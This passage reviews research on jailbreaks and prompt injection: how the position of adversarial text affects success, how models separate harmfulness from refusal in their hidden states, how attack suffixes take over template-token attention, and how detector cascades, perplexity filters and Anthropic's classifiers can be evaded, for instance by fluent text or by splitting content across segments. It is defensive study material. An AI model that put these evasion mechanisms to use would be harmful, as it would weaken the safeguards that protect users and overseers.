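### A classifier attacked in three places

The clearest measurement of position and attack success comes from a paper on adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, turned Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, into a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. They then attacked it with the same number of added tokens at the start of the review, 90% of the way through, or at the end. An attack succeeded if it turned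 a correct label into a wrong one:

| Position of the added tokens | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 90% of the way through | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| End | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The undefended classifier labelled 97% of unaltered reviews correctly. If the success rate is a share of all the reviews, placing the attack at the end flipped nearly every correct label.

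The defence freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. For a hidden state h, the corrected version is

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R selects a limited number of directions in the hidden state (64 in the main experiments). The correction replaces the values along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. During training, the method searches for the small shift in the hidden states that does most to cause a wrong label, then adjusts R, W and b so that the classifier gives the right label with and without the shift.

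The correction applies to a run of tokens at the end of the text. In a separate test with attacks at the end, success was 61% when it covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. He and colleagues explain this with the formula for attention. The output at the last position T is a weighted sum over all positions t:

o(T) = Σ α(T, t) v(t)

Here, v(t) is the information from token t and α(T, t) is its weight at the last position. Correcting only the last token leaves v(t) altered for the tokens just before it, and these values still enter the sum.

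He and colleagues explain the effect of position similarly. The classifier makes its prediction from the hidden state of the last token, and text elsewhere can affect that state only through attention. They therefore expect earlier text to be less effective, which fits the order of the results without the defence.

Distance from the end is probably not the whole explanation. An attacker who adds tokens at the end also chooses the last token, whose hidden state the classifier uses. This advantage disappears as soon as any ordinary text follows. Text at the start has a different advantage, because it can influence every later token, and those tokens can influence the last one. The middle row does not show whether distance alone explains the results, because inserting text 90% of the way through leaves 10 tokens after it in a 100-token review and 50 in a 500-token one. A test at fixed distances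 from the end, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 tokens, would show whether success falls gradually or drops as soon as the attacker no longer controls the last token.

### Whether the explanation applies to chat models

A chat model also computes its next token from the last position, so the explanation could partly apply to it. But the application usually adds formatting tokens after the user's message, so the attacker doesn't control the last token. A chat model writes a long response, and each new token becomes the last position for the next step. It may start to comply and then refuse, whereas the classifier gives one label. He and colleagues tested only classifiers and left chat models for future work.

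*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a detector that identifies signs of harm in a chat model's hidden states. On Llama-8B, the detector's F1 was 86.3 with the last token's hidden state and 80.6 with the first token's. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the F1 to 81.5. Information about harm therefore seems to collect near the end, and later text seems to weaken it. These results are about what a detector can find, not whether the model refuses.

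*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several guard models that read text from left to right became much less accurate when the harmful part came earlier in a longer text.

Prompt injections can also work better near the end. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, the attack success rate in a code review task was 0.53 with the injection at the front and 0.87 with it at the end. If text near the end has more influence, that helps an attacker who wants the model to follow the injected text. It could help the defender when the text is something the model should refuse, because the model is more likely to notice it.

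### Harmful passages in harmless tasks

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines that second situation, in which a user asks for something ordinary, such as a translation, but the supplied material contains harmful text. The request itself gives the model no reason to refuse, so a refusal depends on the model detecting the harmful text.

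For the position test, the researchers combined each of 94 hateful passages, about 100 tokens long, with four harmless passages of similar length and tried the hateful passage in all five positions. This kept the total length and the share of harmful text about the same. Two people judged each response, because the researchers had found that automatic classifiers became unreliable when the position or share of harmful text changed. Such a classifier could create an apparent position effect or hide a real one.

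In the translation task, Llama 3 produced harmful responses most often when the passage was third, at a rate of 0.800. Llama 2's rate was highest, at 0.511, when the passage was fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo had their lowest rates when the passage was last. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which have weaker safeguards, produced fewer harmful responses when the passage was in the middle than when it was at the beginning.

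The last result could look like a sign of caution, but the researchers read the responses and found that the two models had not refused. They had left out the material in the middle. Chu and colleagues think that position has two opposing effects, which one can write as

P(harmful response) = P(model uses the passage) × P(model does not refuse, if it uses the passage)

Two models can neglect the middle of a prompt equally, yet moving a harmful passage there can make one appear safer and the other more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, both models use the passage every time when it comes first, but only 80% of the time when it is in the middle. One model never refuses, so its rate of harmful responses falls from 100% to 80%. The other refuses 60% of the time when the passage comes first, so its rate starts at 40%. When the passage is in the middle, this model detects the harm less often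 and refuses only 20% of the passages it uses, so its rate rises to 64%.

Moving the passage to the middle made much less difference when the models had to write posts on the topic of the material, though most of them still had slightly higher rates there. All six models in the position test came out by 2024. The main part of the study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which gave harmful responses in 36% and 39% of cases, but Chu and colleagues did not test how position affected them. The work of Li and colleagues suggests that large recent models would leave out less of the middle, but it doesn't show whether they would be more likely to refuse.

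In another experiment, Chu and colleagues varied the harmful share of a ten-passage text from 10% to 100%. In four models, the rate of harmful responses was between 0.289 and 0.489 lower at 100% than at 10%. The researchers always added harmful passages from the beginning of the text onward, so a larger share also put harmful text closer to the end. Since Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo were least likely to respond harmfully when the harmful passage came last, position may account for part of the drop in those two models.

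### Changing one functional part of a prompt

A sentence's position in a prompt is often related to its purpose. For example, a prompt may first give the model a role, then state the task, and end with examples. If changing the first sentence has little effect, the reason may be that the sentence comes first or that it only describes a role.

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the purpose of each part of a prompt with a method called PromptAnatomy, which labels each sentence as a role, a directive (the main instruction), additional information, output formatting or an example. The researchers altered one part at a time, in five ways that ranged from adding stray characters to deleting the whole part, and tested five models on medical questions, translation, password strength and code generation. They counted an alteration as successful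 if the model failed the task, for instance by giving a wrong answer or a poor translation, so the success rates do not measure compliance with harmful requests.

The directive was the most fragile part. The averages below are for GPT-4o and cover all four tasks and all five kinds of alteration, without the filter that the researchers also used to select the most disruptive changes:

| Part altered | Average failure rate |
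|---|---|
| Directive | 65% |
| Control | 56% |
| Additional information | 55% |
| Output formatting | 53% |
| Examples | 52% |
| Role | 51% |

The control was meant to leave every meaningful part alone. Zheng and colleagues write that it had the lowest rates, but in these averages only the directive has a clearly higher rate than the control. The same is broadly true of Claude 3.7, with 63% for the directive and 54% for the control. The results are therefore good evidence that the directive matters more than the other parts, but weak evidence for any ranking among the rest. The directive's lead is also partly trivial, because removing it took away the instruction to translate, and GPT-4o then failed 99.5% of the translation tasks.

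The researchers altered each part of the prompt only in its original position, so they did not separate the effect of its purpose from the effect of its position. To do that, they would have to put the same directive at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical prompts, and alter it in each place.

PromptAnatomy gives GPT-4o one sentence to label at a time, with up to two sentences on either side for context, because GPT-4o sometimes left out sentences when asked to label a whole prompt at once. In one prompt, it left out two sentences from the middle. If a defender asks a model to mark the suspicious parts of a long prompt, the model could also leave out sentences.

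### Testing more than one place

Many jailbreak tests put adversarial text only at the end of the prompt. The attack study *SlotGCG* found that the end is not always the most vulnerable position. A second attack study, *Beyond Suffixes*, found that testing only one fixed position can make a model look more robust than it is.

Testing at only one position can also give a misleading impression of a defence. In the film review test, the defence reduced the success rate by 73% when the added tokens were at the end, but by only 8% when they were at the start, where there was less to gain. With the defence in place, the success rate was highest (0.34) when the tokens were 90% of the way through, compared with 0.26 at the end. That difference is too small to be certain about with 100 reviews, but the weakest position may change after a defence is added, so testers should look for it again. The same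 applies to erase-and-check if the defender uses the version that assumes the added text is at the end.

Results for each position are more useful than a single average. Without the defence, the average success rate over the three positions was 60%, but an attacker who could put the text at the end would have succeeded 97% of the time. For a jailbreak, the highest rate is usually the relevant one, because the user writes the whole message and can put text anywhere in it. In a prompt injection, the attacker may have less choice. Someone who posts a product review can't decide where it appears in the list a model summarises, so an average over realistic positions may be a better estimate of the risk.

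Testing several positions gives the attacker more tries. If a request counts as a success when any of five positions works, the extra tries raise the measured success rate even if position has no effect. A fair comparison would give the attacker five tries at a single position.

For each position, the tester should count refusals, omissions and harmful responses separately. A harmless passage can serve as a control. If the model leaves that passage out of a translation when it is in the middle, a low rate of harmful responses at that position is not evidence of safety. The tester also needs to check the judge against human labels at each position, since a judge that misses the middle of a long response would make the middle look safer than it is.

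## Experiments on the model's internal states

Moving or deleting text can show that a passage affects the response, but not how. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record and change the numbers that the model computes between the prompt and the response. Their experiments suggest that detecting a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate processes, and that some jailbreaks mainly disrupt refusal.

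### Attention, hidden states and template tokens

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and small models typically have about 30. Each token has a hidden state, usually a list of a few thousand numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and another component then transforms each token's state separately. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens differently.

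A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, the hidden state of "How" therefore contains nothing about the password, but that of the question mark can contain information about the whole question.

Template tokens are the formatting tokens after the user's message. They are the same for every prompt, so any difference in their hidden states between two prompts must come from the earlier text. The model computes the first token of its response from the hidden state of the last template token.

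These tokens seem to matter for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models harmful requests with and without them. Removing them lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

### Blocking, copying and steering

Blocking attention stops information from passing directly between two spans of text. A model calculates a raw score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a researcher sets a raw score to minus infinity, its weight becomes 0. A change in the response then shows that the connection mattered. However, the remaining weights grow because they must still add up to 1. If 60% of a template token's weight was on the blocked span, its other weights become 2.5 times as large.

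Copying activations, or activation patching, uses two runs of the model, such as one with a refused request and one with a jailbreak. The researcher replaces some of the internal values in one run with those from the other, then lets the computation continue. It is also possible to copy only along one direction v, a vector of length 1:

h_new = h − (h · v)v + (h_ref · v)v

Here, h is the hidden state in the run under study and h_ref is the hidden state in the other run. The formula replaces the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

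Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states of many prompts:

h_new = h + av

The number a sets the steering strength, and steering too strongly can make the model write nonsense. The direction is often the difference between two averages. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (4, 1).

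### What the model's mistakes reveal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so typical examples can't show whether a hidden state reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied requests that models wrongly answered or refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to answer the harmless finance question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

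They measured whether each hidden state was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

A positive score means that the state is closer to the first group. The mistakes fell into opposite groups at the two tokens:

| Hidden state | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
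|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Last template token | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The states therefore seem to group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also tested nearby tokens, but the states for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

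Punctuation could produce part of this result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings. If most harmful examples end in a word and most harmless ones in a full stop, a direction that separates the two sets may partly measure the full stop. The direction probably also measures something else, because models with the same training data gave similar readings even when the researchers compared only prompts with the same ending. Studies of this token should use the same mix of endings in the harmful and harmless sets.

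### The reply inversion task

Steering provides evidence beyond how the examples group. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token, then added each to harmless requests. At the best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and all of them with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

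This test can't distinguish the two directions, because a model might refuse either when it now represents the request as harmful or when it has been pushed directly towards refusal. The reply inversion task separates these possibilities by asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is the agreeable word, "Certainly", if the request could cause harm, and "No" otherwise.

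| Direction added to a harmless request | Ordinary request | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Model often refuses | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Model refuses | Mostly stays "No" |

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction generally did not. This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. Punctuation alone would not easily explain why one of them changes a judgement about harm.

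The comparison is not entirely even, though, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token. The refusal direction had almost no effect otherwise. It may also make the answer "No" more likely simply because that word is natural in a refusal, so the answer doesn't prove that the model still represents the request as harmless.

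Later work found a similar separation in other models. *HARC* (2026) reported it in five model families, though only at certain layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmfulness remained easier to detect than refusal when an attack spanned several messages. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm signal peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.10.

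A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles in many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, their typical cosine is about ±0.016. However, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates that hidden states at the point where the response begins vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With 15, their typical cosine would be about ±0.26. A value of 0.10 can therefore be higher or lower than chance, depending on where the researcher measures it. This makes the steering experiments more informative than the angle.

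### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewordings made harmful requests look harmless at the last instruction token. Other jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal strong, which a detector can still use to identify the attack. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies a prompt from the harmfulness signal alone. It caught 75% of successful persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, but did worse than Llama Guard 3 on some kinds of text that its examples did not cover.

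Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play prompts that stated the harmful request openly. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how much of the usual difference between the model's hidden states for the two requests remained under role-play. A value of 1 means the difference was as strong as without role-play, and 0 means none of it remained along the usual direction.

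In the later layers, when role-play stopped the model from refusing, the value was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the response. When the model still refused, the value at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Role-play therefore seems to weaken the signal considerably even when the model still refuses. For most of the models, the system prompt also differed between the two conditions, so role-play may not account for the whole change.

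The refusal signal also responds to individual words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how far each word in a model's vocabulary shifts the hidden state towards refusal just before the response begins. In the eight models they tested, adding a word that causes a large shift could make the model refuse a harmless prompt. This may help explain why Llama 3 refused the question about options.

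### Why attention weights can mislead

Even if the template tokens are so important, the words they attend to most are not necessarily the ones responsible for the response. Each token contributes α(T, t) v(t), so a large attention weight has little effect if the vector v(t) is short. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4.

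*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT, an older language model, gave very large attention weights to separator tokens and punctuation. The vectors for these tokens tended to be short, so a map of attention weights would have highlighted commas and full stops even though they contributed little.

Another problem with following attention through several layers is that earlier tokens have more routes to the end of the prompt, because their information can pass through more tokens along the way. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) calculates that a 28-layer model has 28 routes from the token just before the last one, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. Methods that add up all the routes therefore tend to favour early tokens. One of them, attention flow, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

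Jin and colleagues' own method scores each token by its strongest route. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing the tokens. Attention weights evidently contain useful information when suitably combined, but these tests involved looking up facts in a text, not refusals.

Changing the attention weights is a more direct test of whether they matter. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that small models gave to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions did not improve overall.

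### Why added endings work

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied automatically generated text added to the end of harmful requests. Their main model was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the added text to one later span at a time.

Blocking the added text's connection to the template tokens almost always restored refusal, while blocking its direct connection to the first words of the response did so only occasionally. The added text therefore seems to act mainly by changing the template tokens' hidden states, which then affect the response.

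The added text might work only by getting the model to begin with words of agreement, after which it keeps going. To test this, the researchers fixed the opening words in advance, so the added text was not needed to produce them. For most of the added texts, blocking the connection to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. Getting the model to agree at the start is therefore probably only part of the effect.

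They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request. This changed the outcome in most of the 300 pairs. Unlike blocking, copying doesn't increase the remaining attention weights, so it provides separate evidence that these few tokens are important.

### The dominance score

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues built on Kobayashi and colleagues' approach. At a given layer, let Y be the whole vector that attention adds to that token's hidden state, and let Y(S) be the part that comes from a span S. The span's dominance score is

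D(S) = [Y(S) · Y] / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose that, in a space of two dimensions, attention adds the following vectors:

| Span | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (0.4, −1) | 0.10 |
| Adversarial text | (3, 2) | 0.75 |
| Everything else | (0.6, −1) | 0.15 |
| Total | (4, 0) | 1.00 |

The adversarial text has the highest score because most of the total comes from it. Its contribution along the second dimension doesn't affect its score, since the other spans cancel it. A span whose contribution points in the opposite direction to the total gets a negative score, and another span can then score above 1. The score measures how much of the attention output comes from a span, but not whether that output makes the model refuse or comply.

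The researchers averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers. The automatically generated endings scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful request itself scored very low. However, the scores of the added endings varied widely among failed attacks, so a high score would not be a reliable sign that an attack had worked.

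### A defence that weakens the strongest connections

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned this into a defence that needs no further training and doesn't have to know where the adversarial text is:

1. It considers every connection from the user's tokens to the template tokens, in every layer and attention head.
2. It selects the 1% with the highest attention weights.
3. It multiplies their contributions by 0.1 while the model writes its response.

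They tested this on 1,500 prompts with automatically generated endings. They also measured usefulness with AlpacaEval and with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
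| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The success rate fell by more than half in every model, and neither usefulness score fell by more than about 2 points. The answers to harmless requests did change, and their ROUGE-L overlap with the originals averaged between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 would mean identical wording. The small drop in AlpacaEval suggests most of the new answers were about as good as the old ones.

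The defence selects connections by attention weight. These weights can be misleading, but they only have to pick out enough of the harmful connections for the defence to work, and the success rates show that they did. Like Token Highlighter, the defence changes every prompt, so a selected connection does not by itself indicate an attack.

The defence may be less effective against attacks in fluent language, since the hand-written jailbreaks had much lower dominance scores. The test also did not include adaptive attacks, which might succeed more often.

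### Whether one direction explains every jailbreak

*Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction could control refusal across many prompts. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. This account of refusal is global because it uses the same direction for every prompt. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could have the same effect.

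A direction that controls refusal does not necessarily explain why a given jailbreak worked. Suppose one jailbreak eliminates only the harmfulness signal and another eliminates only the refusal signal. On average, each signal would fall by half, even though neither jailbreak halves either signal.

The harmfulness signal also varies with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2's harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with its directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal directions. In the reply inversion task, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to every request in that category. Subtracting a direction averaged over all categories did so only 52% of the time.

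In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak. (This is not the Kumar who developed erase-and-check.) Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused and searches for a small set of changes to the hidden states that restores the refusal.

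It chooses among directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. People can often interpret these directions, for instance as "requests for computer code". For each token i and direction v, LOCA estimates the effect of copying that component from the refused run:

estimated change = (∇KL · v) × [(h_ref − h) · v]

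KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of the response are from those in the refused run. To estimate how much a copy would change KL, LOCA multiplies how steeply KL rises as a token's hidden state moves along v by how far the copy would move that state. If the slope is 0.5 and the move is −2, the estimated change is −1. LOCA makes the copy with the most negative estimate, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

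On Llama 3.1, LOCA restored refusal with about six to eight copies on average in the early layers. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it needed about nine copies and worked reliably only from around layer 36. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to this task, generally failed even after 20 copies. LOCA did better because it estimated the effect separately for each token and updated the estimates after every copy.

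In one jailbreak of Llama, two copies at layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One copy, at a template token, strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests, and the other, at a punctuation mark in the user's message, weakened a direction associated with requests for computer code. Looking only at a refusal direction would have missed the second change. But at layer 3, it took five copies to make the model refuse, and the last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted that direction.

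Across jailbreaks of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens from the user's message in the early layers, then shifted towards template tokens and punctuation in the middle layers. This makes LOCA a poor guide to where the attacker's text is, because by the middle layers the information that affects refusal has often moved to tokens the attacker didn't write. To find which words to delete, a defender would have to trace that information back to the tokens it came from.

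The explanations may also be less specific than they seem. LOCA has to pair each token of the jailbreak with one from the plain request, and pairing them at random worked about as well. The copied values may therefore carry a general signal that the request is harmful, rather than information about a particular word. A different set of copies might also restore refusal, since LOCA picks the best next step each time without checking every combination.

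LOCA mainly counts a refusal as restored if the first token matches that of the original refusal. This test can't distinguish a refusal from a jailbroken response when both start with the same word, such as "I". That happened in 10% of eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for the smaller Gemma 2. LOCA also did better than the earlier methods in a check of complete responses on 50 Llama jailbreaks. But it needs the plain version of the request, which a defender who receives only the jailbreak doesn't have, so it is a tool for studying known attacks.

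These local results are compatible with a common refusal signal near the end of the prompt, which different jailbreaks weaken in different ways. Strengthening that signal for every prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues used steering to counter part of a role-play prompt, refusals of matching harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

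*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to have several directions that can each cause refusal. Jailbreaks weakened five of these directions by 10% to 58%, but did not suppress all of them at once.

### Small and open models

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Ben-Tov and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion, and Kumar and Ahuja's largest model had 27 billion. All these models have published weights, which outsiders need to block attention or copy activations. The companies that develop the largest models could run the same experiments on them, but these results don't show what the companies would find.

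Even models of similar size differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this by copying parts of the hidden states between matched requests. In OLMo 3, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and not on the wider set of moral distinctions the model used when judging right and wrong. In Llama 3.1, it depended on a broader range of moral content.

The study also included GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning could change whether the model refuses, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt may not determine the response. Experiments on such models would also have to track the signals through the reasoning.

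## Detection with several models and against attackers who adapt

A check that reads every prompt has to be accurate and use little compute. Developers can ease the conflict between these goals by dividing the work among several models. A second model may catch attacks that the first one misses, and a check that uses little compute can reduce the number of prompts that a more demanding one has to read. Most systems of this kind judge a whole text and do not identify the harmful part.

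### Parallel checks, cascades and streaming guards

In a parallel arrangement, a second model checks the prompt while the main model starts to answer it. The application holds back the answer until the second model clears the prompt. This adds little delay, but the developer pays for two models on every prompt.

In a cascade, a cheap check runs on every prompt and sends only the suspicious ones to a costlier check. This saves money, but an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second.

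A streaming guard checks the response as the main model writes it and can stop the model partway, but it has to classify sentences before they are complete. Developers can combine these arrangements, for example by using a cascade to check a response as it appears.

### What combining detectors does to cost and errors

Suppose the first check in a cascade uses 1 unit of compute per prompt and flags 5% of prompts for a second check that uses 20 units. The cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per prompt, a tenth of the compute needed to run the second check on every prompt.

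Suppose the first check detects 98% of attacks and the second 95%. The cascade blocks an attack only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the cascade detects 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of attacks, which is less than either check detects alone. If the checks ran in parallel and either could block a prompt, they would detect 1 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 99.9%. But every prompt would require 21 units, and a false alarm from either check would block a harmless prompt.

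The assumption of independence hardly matters for the cascade's detection rate, which must be between 0.93 and 0.95 however much the errors overlap. It matters much more for the parallel pair, which misses 0.1% of attacks if the errors are independent but 2% if the second check misses every attack that the first one misses.

False positives also add up when a detector checks fragments. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless fragments will flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) of harmless prompts with 20 fragments. To keep the rate for whole prompts at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of fragments. In practice the errors probably cluster, since a detector that wrongly flags one paragraph of a medical leaflet may also flag the next. Fewer harmless prompts would then be affected, but each would have several false flags.

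### SelfDefend and the quoted passage

In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two sets of instructions for a second model that checks the prompt in parallel with the main model. In the direct version, the second model must quote a part of the prompt that breaks its safety policy or seems intended as a jailbreak, or answer "No" if there is none. In the intent version, it must summarise the real aim of the request in one sentence and then quote any violation from that summary. Most harmless prompts need only a "No", so the check rarely delays the main model's answer.

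Only the direct version gives a location in the prompt. It is also incomplete, because the instructions let the model give just one harmful passage even if there are several. The intent version gives a phrase from the model's summary, and that phrase may not appear in the prompt.

With GPT-4 in both roles, the direct version reduced the average attack success rate over ten kinds of attack from about 0.32 to 0.05. With GPT-3.5, the direct version helped much less, and the intent version did better, reducing the rate from 0.655 to 0.236. For nine of the ten attacks, the judge checked only for refusal phrases, so the figures are more useful for comparing the versions than for assessing how dangerous any attack is. Both models are several generations old.

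Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to train two small versions of Llama 2, one for each set of instructions. These added an average of 0.01 seconds or less to ordinary prompts. The researchers automatically scored the quoted passages for similarity to the original harmful request. On hand-written jailbreaks, the passages quoted by the direct model scored 0.932, compared with 0.685 for the full prompts. On requests in Bengali, the passages scored 0.687 and the full prompts 0.677. The first result suggests that the model usually found the request among the surrounding text. But the score compares meanings, so unlike the overlap measure in the *PromptLocate* tests, it does not measure whether the model quoted the right words.

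The researchers also ran both small models together and flagged a prompt if either model did. Their results make it possible to test the assumption of independence. These are the shares of attacks on GPT-3.5 that the models missed:

| Attack | Direct model | Intent model | Both, if errors were independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 26.2% | 29.7% | 7.8% | 21.3% |
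| Requests in Bengali | 74.9% | 57.8% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| One type of disguised request | 78.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% |

On the hand-written jailbreaks, the pair missed almost three times as many attacks as it would have if the two models' misses were independent. On the disguised requests, the direct model caught nothing that the intent model had missed. This overlap is not surprising, since both models started from the same version of Llama 2 and were trained on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. The pair's false positive rate was almost the sum of the two models' rates. Of 805 ordinary prompts, the direct model flagged 3.2%, the intent model 0.4%, and the pair 3.4%.

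### Perplexity filters

A much cheaper check uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a request has 20 such tokens and an attacker adds 20 garbled ones, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to √(20 × 5,000), or about 316, and a filter with a threshold of 100 would flag it.

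A fluent addition avoids this because its tokens are about as predictable as those of other text. If the 20 added tokens each also had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would stay at 20. The filter measures only whether the wording is unusual, regardless of the content of the request.

The SelfDefend study tested such a filter. The filter let through between 0% and 11% of attacks with garbled, automatically generated endings, depending on the model under attack, but it let through every prompt from the other nine kinds of attack. It wrongly flagged only 0.6% of ordinary prompts. The researchers say the garbled attacks were trivial to detect because they had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in the benchmark that supplied those attacks' requests.

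Averaging over a long text can also hide garbled tokens. In a 2,000-token document, the 20 garbled tokens from the example would raise the perplexity only from 20 to about 21. A defender can instead calculate perplexity for short stretches of text, which also shows roughly where the garbled tokens are, but each additional stretch adds a chance of a false positive.

### Anthropic's classifier cascade

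The most detailed evidence from a commercial system comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, it introduced two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past this pair by spreading harmful content over harmless-looking segments or by disguising the response.

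Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then screened traffic with a model that used about a third as much compute as a newer version of the exchange classifier, and sent about 10% of traffic on to that classifier. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for some 77%. At these figures, reducing the first stage's compute would save more than sending fewer exchanges to the second.

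The final version therefore uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe is a weighted sum of values from Claude's hidden states, which the model has to compute anyway, so it adds very little computation. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier also evaluates the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the classifier can reverse the probe's result, but a very high probe score still has an effect.

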